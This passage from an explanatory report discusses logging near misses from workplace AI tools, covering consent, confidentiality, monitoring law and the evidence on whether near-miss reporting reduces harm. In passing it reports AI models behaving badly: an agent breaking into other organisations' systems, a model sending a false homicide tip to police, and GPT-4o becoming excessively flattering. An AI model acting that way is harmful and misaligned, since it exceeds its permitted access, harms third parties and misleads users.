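|---|---|
| To be questioned | "Can I ask what you had to fix last week?" |
| To have the answer recorded | "Can I put the invented ruling in the log?" |
| To be quoted or described | "Can I write that you only looked it up because the name seemed odd?" |
| To have the record passed on or reused | "Can I send this to the company that sold us the tool?" |

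The employee might accept the first two but refuse the third, because the remark about the name makes them look careless. The office would then lose the most useful detail in the interview.

Canada's research ethics policy, the Panel on Research Ethics' *TCPS 2 (2022)*, defines consent as "free, informed and ongoing", so people can change their minds after they have spoken. European data protection law also distinguishes between uses of personal data. In *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the national regulators, gives the example of a retailer that asks customers for a single consent to send them marketing e-mails and share their details with other companies. The consent is invalid because customers can't accept one use without the other.

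Someone who files a report without being asked has chosen to talk about the event and have it recorded, but may not have agreed to let the supplier read about it. Someone who answers a manager's question may not have freely chosen even to talk about it.

### Can an employee say no?

The European Data Protection Board thinks employees are unlikely to feel free to refuse their employer's request to use their data, so it considers their consent valid only in exceptional cases, when refusing has no adverse consequences at all. For example, an employer can ask staff to consent to being filmed in the background if those who refuse get equivalent desks elsewhere during filming. A trade union guide, Community's *Know your data protection rights* (2021), gives the example of an anonymous survey that staff can opt into or ignore. Greece's regulator fined the accounting firm PwC €150,000 for wrongly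 relying on staff consent, according to Blake Morgan's *€150,000 GDPR fine for wrongly using consent*.

Managers can put pressure on staff without meaning to. Northeastern University's *Research involving employees* (2025) warns that employees may think taking part in a study will help their next evaluation or a request for flexible hours. Iowa State University's *Vulnerable Populations* (2023) explains that US research rules require a consent process that minimises the possibility of coercion. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Research Involving Employees as Subjects* goes further and forbids researchers to make participation part of anyone's job.

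A manager who asks whether a false ruling went out to a client is doing ordinary management, and the employee may have to answer. An office that questions staff about its own AI tools usually isn't doing research, so the research rules probably don't apply to it. But the manager shouldn't call an interview voluntary if the employee would get into trouble for refusing.

If the office wants voluntary answers, it can borrow methods from researchers. Northeastern University suggests that someone who doesn't supervise the participants should recruit them and collect the data. *A Brief Workplace Training Program to Support Help-Seeking for Mental Ill-Health* describes a trial in which managers and human-resources staff send the invitations but can't see the answers or find out who took part.

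In an office of ten, everyone can see who goes into the interview room, so the interviewer could invite everybody and let anyone who prefers not to answer spend the ten minutes on something else. Colleagues then couldn't tell whether someone had refused or had nothing to report. The interviewer should still count refusals separately, because recording them as "nothing went wrong" would make the AI tools look safer than they are.

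### What staff knew in Bern and Ferrara

The Bern nurses gave written consent before their month of error slips began, and filling in the slips remained voluntary. Küng and colleagues promised to protect the nurses' identities, and the canton's ethics board approved the study. The nurses returned most of the slips, so asking for consent did not prevent a usable count.

The arrangement still had gaps. A nurse who regretted submitting a slip couldn't withdraw it, because nobody knew who had written which slip. Some slips described doctors' faulty prescriptions. Only nurses took part in the study, so it recorded these errors without the doctors' consent, although the slips didn't name them.

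In Ferrara, staff knew that researchers were collecting their reports, but not that the two observers were checking them. Two of the paper's authors, who encouraged staff to report, also knew only about the staff's forms. The hospital's ethics committee approved the study. Capuzzo and colleagues don't mention asking staff for consent to the observation or telling them about it afterwards.

Canada's current rules are a useful comparison, although they didn't apply to an Italian study in 2003. The Justice Institute of British Columbia's *Free and Informed Consent* lists the conditions for altering the usual consent. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, be unlikely to harm participants' welfare, and be impossible or impracticable to do properly with prior consent. Researchers must also debrief participants whenever that is possible, practicable and appropriate.

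The Ferrara study probably meets the practicability condition. Staff would probably have filled in more forms if they had known someone was checking them, so the measured reporting rate depended on the deception. The hospital could have found the switched-off alarms without deceiving anyone, by announcing occasional spot checks of alarm settings.

The risk to staff was low but real. Each unit had four beds, with one nurse for every two patients and two doctors during the day. The observers' forms gave the unit, date and shift, so a manager could have traced an event to about four people.

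The better count probably justified hiding the observers' purpose for nine mornings, but it wouldn't justify never telling staff. A debriefing after the last form could not have affected the results, and it would have let staff ask the researchers to leave out events that involved them. The researchers could also have told staff at the outset that someone would check the forms, without saying who or when. That might have raised reporting a little, but staff would at least have agreed to a check.

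### Errors that someone else made

If an employee tells the interviewer that a colleague sent out an invented ruling, the colleague hasn't agreed to anything. The interviewer couldn't have asked the colleague first, because the interviewer didn't know what the employee would say.

The colleague shouldn't be able to veto a record of what the AI tool did, since anyone could then suppress evidence of a dangerous flaw. But the log doesn't need to describe the colleague. If the office wants to add that the colleague failed to check the ruling, it should ask for their account first, because they may have checked it in a database that was wrong.

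The interviewer also can't promise the employee that the colleague will never see the notes, because UK workers can generally ask to see personal information their employer holds about them. *Data protection and monitoring workers*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warns that these requests can be hard to handle when a record also contains other people's information. It is safer to keep the reporter's name out of any entry that describes somebody else.

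A casual remark raises a similar problem. Suppose an employee jokes over lunch that the AI has "invented another judge", and the manager enters this in the log. The employee was making conversation and gave none of the four permissions. The manager could go back and ask for them. If the employee says no, the manager can still test the tool with questions about case law and log any rulings it invents, without using the remark.

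### When the interviewer has to act

Suppose an employee admits in a confidential interview that a client still has a summary with the wrong filing deadline, and the real deadline is Friday. The interviewer can't keep this secret and let the client miss the deadline.

Employees should know the limits of confidentiality before they speak. Acadia Research Ethics Board's *Consent form items* (2024) requires researchers to state any relevant duty to disclose information, and to whom. It also requires a warning that employers may have legal access to anything people send on the employer's equipment. An interviewer who promises confidentiality and then collects answers through office e-mail may be unable to keep that promise.

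The exception to confidentiality has to be narrow. A promise to keep a report confidential "unless someone could have been harmed" would exclude every near miss by definition. A better exception covers harm that has already happened or that someone can still prevent. Even then, the interviewer can limit what they disclose. They can give the client the right date without saying who got it wrong, and they can first give the employee the chance to call the client.

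Observers have the same problem. One who sees that a ventilator alarm is off has a strong reason to speak up, even if doing so spoils the study. Capuzzo and colleagues don't explain what their observers were supposed to do.

### Using a report to judge the reporter

A manager preparing a performance review may want to see how many errors an employee has reported. The ICO describes a similar case in which an employer collects network connection data to see whether it has enough desks. The employer should not reuse that data to manage performance unless it identifies a new lawful basis and establishes that the new use is necessary and proportionate.

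Asking employees for permission to use their near-miss reports in a performance review doesn't help much, because few would feel free to refuse the manager who is about to review them. Counting the reports would also make people who report often look careless.

If reports earn credit in performance reviews, colleagues who stay silent look worse by comparison and reporting becomes less voluntary, though the practice is harder to object to when an employee wants the credit. *Employees as Research Participants* argues that neither joining a study nor refusing should affect an employee's evaluation or promotion. An office could apply this by thanking people for their reports and keeping report counts out of reviews.

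Under Canadian research ethics rules, researchers who use only non-identifiable information collected for another purpose need an ethics review but not consent, according to the Justice Institute of British Columbia's *Privacy and Confidentiality*. A log from an office of eight would rarely qualify, because its entries could usually be traced to individuals.

### Organisations that don't want to be named

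In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed four kinds of unintended behaviour by its models. It didn't name the organisations involved and gave less detail about each case, explaining that the organisations had asked not to be named and that it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the US. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

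The Philadelphia police, one of those affected, soon identified themselves. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. Two days later, the story was public and the police had issued a statement.

An affected organisation has a good claim to keep its name private while it fixes a weakness that attackers could use. That claim ends once it has fixed the weakness, and is weaker for a public agency, which has to answer to the public. The organisation should not be able to stop the developer from reporting what the model did. The developer could leave the organisation's name out at first and set a date to reconsider.

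Sometimes an affected organisation can't be reached to ask for its agreement. After its three earlier incidents, Anthropic notified all three affected organisations but could reach only two. A lack of response shouldn't prevent a report from being published, but the report shouldn't name the organisation.

### Searching employees' AI chats

An employer that searches staff conversations with an AI tool for errors may also find questions about an illness or a dispute with the boss. In research for the ICO (2023), 70% of the public said they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive.

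The ICO's guidance covers "any form of monitoring" of workers, which almost certainly includes searching their AI chats. The employer first needs one of six lawful bases. Consent is rarely suitable, for the reasons the EDPB gives. The most flexible basis is "legitimate interests", which requires the employer to show that it has a legitimate purpose, that the search is necessary for that purpose, and that the workers' interests don't override it.

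The necessity requirement would rule out some searches, because the employer has to choose the least intrusive means. If it only wants to know whether clients received invented rulings, it should search the letters, not the chats. If it wants to find the rulings that employees deleted, it may need the chats, but it can have software pick out citations instead of letting a manager read everything.

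The employer would also have to:

- consult staff or their representatives while planning the search, unless it has a good reason not to
- tell staff what it will collect and why before it starts
- meet an extra legal condition if the search is likely to pick up sensitive matters such as health or union membership
- delete the results when it no longer needs them, and not keep them "just in case"

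The employer should also assess the risks to workers' privacy before a search, and must do so if the search is likely to create a high risk. Workers can object to a search that relies on legitimate interests if they give reasons specific to their situation. The employer can refuse if it has compelling grounds that override those reasons.

The ICO accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as when an employer suspects a crime or gross misconduct and telling workers would make it harder to detect. Counting near misses wouldn't qualify, so a UK office would probably break the law if it secretly searched its staff's chats to check their reports, much as the observers checked the staff in Ferrara.

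### Asking each time or announcing a rule

The best argument for asking permission afterwards, entry by entry, is that people can't know before an interview what they will reveal. Afterwards they can read the exact entry, correct it, and decide who else may see it.

Refusals distort the log when employees refuse more often for some kinds of near miss than for others. Suppose an interviewer hears about 20 near misses, five of which involve banned tools. Employees agree to log all 15 that don't involve banned tools, but only two of the five that do. The share involving banned tools then falls from 25% of the near misses the interviewer heard about to about 12% of the 17 in the log. The office still has to respect every refusal. The EDPB calls it "fundamentally unfair" to tell people that their data will be used only if they consent when the organisation is actually relying on another legal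 basis.

The best argument for a standing rule, announced in advance, is that it accounts for the employer's power over staff. If employees can't freely refuse, a rule that limits what the employer may do protects them better than asking for consent they feel they must give. The rule applies to everyone, so nobody draws attention by refusing. It also works for a search of thousands of chats. Its weakness is that the employer writes it and may later want to widen it. Staff who distrust the rule may also move their AI use to private phones.

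The two approaches suit different permissions. A standing rule works well for questioning people and recording what the tool got wrong. Quoting someone, or sending an identifiable account outside the office, is rarer and more personal, so there is time to ask and more reason to. As an illustration, an interviewer might ask afterwards:

> "I'd like to log this, without your name, as 'invented ruling in a client letter, caught before sending'. Is that accurate, and are you happy for me to log it? Separately, may I tell the supplier how you spotted it? You can say no to either, and I won't tell your manager."

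An office might announce a standing rule like this, again as an illustration:

> "From 1 March, Priya will ask everyone once a month what our AI tools got wrong. You don't have to answer. She will log the error and the tool but not your name, and delete her notes after three months. We won't use the answers in performance reviews. If someone has been harmed or still could be, Priya will pass on only what is needed to help them, and will tell you first if she can. We won't search your AI chats without consulting you and telling you what we're looking for."

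## Whether a fuller record makes AI use safer

Interviews, searches and rules about names all cost something. They are worth it only if the record they produce makes an office's use of AI safer. The argument that it will has four premises:

1. Near misses have the same causes as the events that do harm.
2. A report reveals those causes to the people who read it.
3. Someone then removes the cause.
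4. The harm avoided is worth more than the reporting costs.

If any of the first three is false, the log can fill up without preventing any harm.

### Heinrich's triangle

The first premise goes back to H. W. Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). Heinrich estimated from insurance claims that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause a minor injury and one disables somebody. Safety managers have since drawn these figures as a triangle with the harmless accidents at the base, and many concluded that reducing the number of harmless accidents would also reduce the number of disabling ones.

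*The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002), a doctoral thesis that traces the history of the accident triangle, reports that later researchers found very different ratios of harmless incidents to serious ones. Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found 600 harmless incidents for every serious injury. West German records suggested 70,000 near accidents for every death, so there is clearly no universal ratio.

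Heinrich also claimed, based on 50,000 accidents, that harmless and serious accidents have the same causes. But he gave each accident only one cause, and apparently nobody checked his choices. The 1980 edition of his book, written with two co-authors, rejected the claim, noting that electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of temporary disabilities.

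Wright argues that both sides confused how often accidents happen with why they happen. A car and a train may collide at a level crossing because the driver tried to beat the train, but the number of deaths depends on things like the train's speed. So whether the ratio is stable doesn't show whether minor and serious accidents have the same causes. That seems right, but the electricity figures are still a practical warning that a factory can halve its minor injuries by tidying the floor without making its wiring any safer.

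### Do near misses and accidents have the same causes?

To test the idea directly, Wright sorted 240 incidents at one British railway company into three groups: those that killed or injured someone, those that damaged property, and near misses. Wright then compared how often each of 21 possible causes appeared in each group. Only three causes differed significantly, and all three made up a larger share of the causes of deaths and injuries than of near misses.

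| Cause | Share of causes, deaths and injuries | Share of causes, near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty procedures | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| Mistakes in reasoning about a situation | 10.2% | 2.3% |
| Poor training | 7.7% | 0.7% |

Wright calls this "qualified support" for common causes. The study had far fewer serious incidents than near misses, so it could easily have missed other differences. The three differences it found may also be partly due to who investigated. Managers investigated the most serious incidents and may have tended to look for problems with training and procedures, whereas Wright followed up drivers' confidential reports.

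Two later studies had similar findings. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) looked at Dutch trains that had passed a red signal and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) analysed 16 French reports of serious near misses and also found support for common causes, but suggested that causes and protections might interact differently in near misses than in accidents.

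All of this evidence comes from transport and compares events of broadly the same kind. The results can look very different when the events differ in kind. Wright describes unpublished work by the safety researcher Hale on a Dutch chemical plant, where almost all the injuries that kept people off work happened during activities such as walking around and using the stairs. Those injuries would be a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, so Hale proposed a separate triangle for each type of event.

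### What a caught citation can predict

Hale's proposal gives a sensible answer for AI. An invented ruling has the same origin whether an employee looks it up and deletes it or nobody checks and it reaches a judge. The harm also depends on where the error occurs. A train that passes a red signal may be in no danger on one stretch of track but hit another train elsewhere. An invented ruling may similarly do no harm in an internal memo but lose a case in a court filing.

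Even within one triangle, the errors people catch tend to be the easy ones to spot, and they may be a small share of the total. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) quotes Raj Ratwani, who directs a centre for human factors at the US hospital group MedStar Health. He describes simulations in which doctors answered patients' messages using AI drafts that contained an error, and 75% of the doctors missed it. At that rate, three errors get through for every one caught, and a cause that is common among caught errors could be rare among missed ones.

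A deleted citation is a much weaker warning of a rare and severe failure, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems. A better warning would be an agent opening the wrong folder, or the faulty test set-ups that Anthropic's monitors found before those set-ups had led to a break-in elsewhere. People who stop checking citations may also stop checking what agents do, so there may be some overlap. But an office can't assume that fewer invented rulings mean safer agents.

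### Near misses can make people bolder

The second premise holds only if readers recognise a near miss as a warning. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and differently only after a failure.

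In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. They felt the risk was lower, though they didn't necessarily think failure was less likely. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, attributes the effect to people interpreting a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur, which leads them to underestimate the danger.

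The details in an account of a near miss can change how people interpret it. In an experiment in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), participants who had read about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves from a hurricane threat than those who had read nothing or those whose account included something obviously alarming.

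Real organisations seem to behave in a similar way. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines improved after accidents, both their own and other airlines', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that carried no clear warning.

These studies concern lucky near misses, such as a letter that went out with a false ruling nobody noticed. But a manager who reads "AI invented a ruling, employee deleted it" could easily be reassured as well, because the check worked. A better entry would add that the employee looked up the ruling only because its name seemed odd, and that the client would otherwise have received it. Nobody appears to have tested whether adding such details changes what managers do about AI.

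A report can also alarm its readers without revealing a cause. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which only 32% to 65% of hospital incident reports contained usable information about contributing factors in the work system. The figure for AI may well be lower, because the person reporting can't see inside the model. Even the developer sometimes struggles to find the cause. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), the cause wasn't obvious to OpenAI, which suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial.

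### Collecting too much and doing too little

The best-known criticism of hospital reporting concerns the third premise. In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae (2015) writes that "we collect too much and do too little." Macrae argues that health care copied aviation's forms and databases but not its investigations. In aviation, a short and possibly inaccurate report prompts someone to find out what happened, and managers have to account for the improvements they make. Hospitals instead count and categorise reports.

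Falls make up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in England's national reporting system, but people rarely learn anything from another report of an ordinary fall. Macrae thinks many reports of the same kind of event suggest a strong culture of reporting but a poor culture of learning. He would ask staff to report serious, specific or surprising events, with a general category for anything else, and give the reports to a team independent of line managers.

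Macrae's article is an argument by an experienced safety researcher, and it doesn't measure how much hospitals would gain by following his advice. Other evidence suggests that reports often lead to no change. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites an earlier study in which only 3% of reports included written advice on preventing a recurrence by the time staff had finished processing them.

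*The Rise of Patient Safety-II* comes closest to a reply to Macrae, though it is a commentary on a different article. It agrees that hospitals collect too many reports and do too little with them, but defends studying them systematically. Its writers analysed more than 60,000 reports and say the lessons enriched their work on safety in primary care. They found value in patterns across thousands of reports, whereas Macrae would rather investigate a few incidents properly.

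Macrae's approach is more practical for a small office. An office that can make one change a month doesn't need 28 reports to choose that change. But it can't decide which events matter until it knows what is going wrong, so it makes sense to ask broadly at first and narrow the questions later.

Seferian and colleagues designed a programme for nurses along these lines. Each unit asks its nurses which problems matter most, then chooses one kind of medication error to target. For three months, the nurses report every case they see, including near misses. Investigators then interview staff for 10 to 15 minutes each, agree on a plan with the unit's leaders, and tell the nurses what they found and what will change. An office could spend one quarter on invented rulings and the next on wrong deadlines.

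### Costs, trivial entries and rewards

If the invented office wrote up all 28 near misses that staff notice each month, and each took ten minutes to report and 20 to review, the work would take 14 hours a month, or 168 a year. If a false ruling that reaches a client takes 40 hours to put right, the reports would have to prevent more than four such cases a year to save time overall. The monthly interviews described earlier would take 40 hours a year, so preventing one case would make up for that time. Neither total includes the time needed to fix anything, and losing one client could outweigh all of these hours.

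Trivial reports take time to review without making AI use safer. *How to improve your near miss reporting*, an article in the workplace-safety magazine ISHN, says that most systems collect two kinds of event, those too serious or too public to hide and "softball" near misses such as paper cuts. It attributes this to systems that inadvertently punish people for reporting anything more substantial.

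Rewards can make this worse. Wright advises against them because staff may file several similar reports or invent some, and reporting may collapse when the rewards end. A quota would probably have the same effect. If the office demanded two near misses a month from each of its ten employees, it would receive 20 reports whether or not the AI had improved. Employees notice an average of 2.8 near misses a month each, so if these occur at random, nearly one employee in four would notice fewer than two. Those employees would have to exaggerate, invent something or miss the quota.

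Staff may also exaggerate without any reward. In the British railway system that supplied some of Wright's data, reporters rated a third of their own incidents as potentially fatal. Wright suggests that they wanted people to take their reports seriously, or imagined everything going wrong at once.

At a workshop on AI risk, described in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), the work psychologist Cristina Banks warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can discourage them from reporting. A bonus for a month without AI errors could have the same effect.

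### What a rise in reports means

A count of reports can't show whether safety has changed or only how much staff report. *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (As'ad, 2026) proposes a framework for hospitals that uses rates and statistical process control, which distinguishes real changes from random variation. That helps, but a real change in the rate may still reflect how much staff report rather than how safe the hospital is.

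In research published in 1996, Amy Edmondson compared nursing teams at two hospitals. She expected the better-led teams to make fewer medication errors, but they had more errors on record. She thought this was because their members felt able to talk about mistakes, while members of other teams hid them. The study covered only a few teams, so it can't establish that more reports generally mean better leadership. But it does show how a manager who rewarded the team with the fewest recorded errors might reward the wrong one. Similarly, in the Sydney audit, the hospital with more incident reports had the lower rate of prescribing errors.

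A jump in reports after an office starts asking its staff about errors, like the 41-fold difference in Bern, shows that the old log was incomplete. It doesn't show that the AI has become worse, or that anyone is safer, since the errors still have to be fixed after they are recorded.

The mix of reports can help show whether a rise comes from prompting staff or from worse care. When Seferian and colleagues first tried their programme on two nursing units in 2019, reports rose from four a week to ten, and the share that were near misses rose from 6% to 47%. Near misses increased about twentyfold, while other reports increased by only about 40%. A sudden deterioration in care would probably have increased both, so most of the rise almost certainly came from the prompting.

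The office can also compare its reports with a regular search of sent letters. If interviews produce more near-miss reports while the search finds fewer false rulings, the office has reason to think the log is helping.

### Programmes that measured harm

Few programmes have measured whether better near-miss reporting reduced harm. Some hospitals run "good catch" programmes, which thank or reward staff for reporting near misses, but published evaluations that measured harm to patients are hard to find.

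The most relevant result comes from the American railways' confidential reporting system, which few companies joined. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, which created it, a team of workers, managers and government officials looks for the root causes of reported events. The company then makes changes, tracks the results and tells its employees about them. Safety+Health's *'Close call' reporting system improves safety for railroads* describes an evaluation at one of the four pilot railways, where derailments fell by about 15%. The programme also included investigation, correction, follow-up and feedback, the four steps that Macrae finds missing in hospitals.

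However, derailments might have fallen anyway, since a railway changes many things over several years. Wright notes that reporting systems are generally hard to evaluate because companies introduce several safety measures at once and nobody knows how long each takes to work. The agency was also evaluating its own programme.

| Evidence | Finding | Strength as evidence that reporting reduces harm |
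|---|---|---|
| US railway pilot | Derailments fell by about 15% | Weak to moderate: one company, and reporting was only part of the programme |
| US airlines, 1990–2007 | Airlines improved after near misses with obvious danger | Moderate for learning from near misses, but not a test of collecting more reports |
| Nursing units in Los Angeles | Prompting brought in many more near misses | None yet: the pilot was not designed to measure a change in harm |
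| "Good catch" programmes | No clear results on harm | None |

Better evidence may come from Los Angeles, where Seferian and colleagues have randomly assigned 20 nursing units to their programme or to the usual arrangements. They do not appear to have published results as of early December 2026.

### One model, many offices

A flaw in an AI model can affect everyone who uses it, whereas a nurse's slip in picking up the wrong bag affects one patient. Ezell and colleagues say that a single problem in how developers build or instruct a system can cause whole classes of incidents. Macrae describes the ideal of safety reporting as finding a defective orange wire in one aircraft, which leads the whole industry to check for it. A court ruling invented by an AI model is closer to that example than a patient's fall is, because the same flaw can affect the model's other users.

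Low capture rates are less of a problem if offices pool their reports. Suppose a flaw causes one near miss a month in each of 1,000 offices, and each office records 2.4% of its near misses. One office would wait an average of three and a half years for its first report. A supplier that received reports from all 1,000 offices would get about 24 in the first month. The next thousand reports would add little except a better idea of how common the flaw is.

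Models change quickly, however, which makes old reports less useful. The office's original log gained about ten entries a year. If the supplier replaces the model every six months, each version gets about five entries, too few to show which version is safer. Every entry should therefore record the model version, or at least the date.

The supplier can often fix a problem that the office can't. Ezell and colleagues mention the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model. In September 2024, Anthropic added an instruction about how Claude should respond to questions about news from after its training ended, possibly because its earlier answers had confused people. Users get a change like that without having to do anything. To diagnose harder cases, Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep records of what an agent did, documentation of the system and information about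 its tools, and to give investigators access to them. An office can contribute the prompt and the faulty output, if client privacy allows.

Hospitals have begun to connect AI errors to their existing safety systems. Healthcare Innovation reports that Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a flag to its incident form so staff can indicate that AI was involved. Clinical reviewers who understand AI help examine some of these reports and work with the people responsible for the tool to find the root cause. Problems that don't affect safety go to a separate inbox.

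MedStar has a similar option on its form, but Ratwani calls it "a weak solution" because staff may not realise that AI caused the problem. A doctor who notices that a symptom is missing from a patient's notes may blame a colleague instead of the software that drafted them. Ratwani also worries about suppliers' incentives. Contracts for electronic health records typically leave the hospital liable, and he sees the same happening with AI. A supplier that isn't liable has less reason to act on a hospital's reports. There seem to be no published figures on how often suppliers fix the workplace errors that customers report.

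MedStar is working towards testing its AI tools regularly, so that it depends less on staff noticing errors. A near-miss log could supply some of the tests. If the office saves the request that produced the invented ruling, it can run the request again whenever the supplier changes the model. One run without the error proves little, because the error may appear only occasionally. But if the new version still invents a ruling 5% of the time, 50 runs have about a 92% chance of revealing the error at least once.
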